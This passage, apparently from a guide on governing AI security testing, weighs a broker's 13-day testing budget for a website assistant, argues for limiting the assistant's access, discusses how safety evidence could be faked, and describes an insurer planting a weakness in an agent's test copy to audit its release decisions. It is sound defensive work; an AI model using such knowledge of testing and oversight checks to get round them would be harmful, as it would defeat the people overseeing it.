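| Review the results and decide what to change | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

Thirteen days is about 6% of one person's working year. That is enough for a genuine programme, since the broker can show an inventory, retests, a drill time and a decision. But the testing is shallow. Two three-day tests will miss attacks that a specialist would find in a fortnight, and the broker can't pay for a second team to estimate how many.

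The broker should therefore rely more on limiting what the website assistant can do than on testing it. If the assistant can't open customer records, an attacker who manipulates it gains little. Several brokers that use the same product could share the cost of one thorough evaluation, though each would still have to check its own settings and documents. If even 13 days is too much, the broker can do without the assistant or restrict it to providing links to published pages.

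### Does every checklist become theatre?

The objection is largely right about fixed lists. Once a company knows that outsiders will ask for an example of a release delayed for safety, someone can label an ordinary delay as a safety decision. The measures in this section are just as easy to distort once a manager's pay depends on them.

Some evidence takes nearly as much work to fake as to produce honestly. To fake a retest, a company would need transcripts, tool logs and release dates that all agree, and an outsider can pick a case at random and check those records against a system the testers don't control. An unannounced drill is even harder to fake. Outsiders can also vary what they ask for, so preparing for last year's questions doesn't help much.

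The insurer also tests the whole chain from finding to decision. Once a year, the head of security plants a serious weakness in the test copy of an agent before a planned release. The only other people who know are the chief operating officer and the engineer who compares the copy with the live system, who would otherwise report the difference. A single miss by the testers could be bad luck. If they find the weakness, the head of security checks whether it reaches the report with the right severity and whether the agent's owner holds the release. She reveals the exercise as soon as the owner has decided, so that engineers don't spend days on a repair. If the owner approves the release despite the finding, the insurer learns, more directly than from its other measures, that the problem lies in its decisions rather than its tests.
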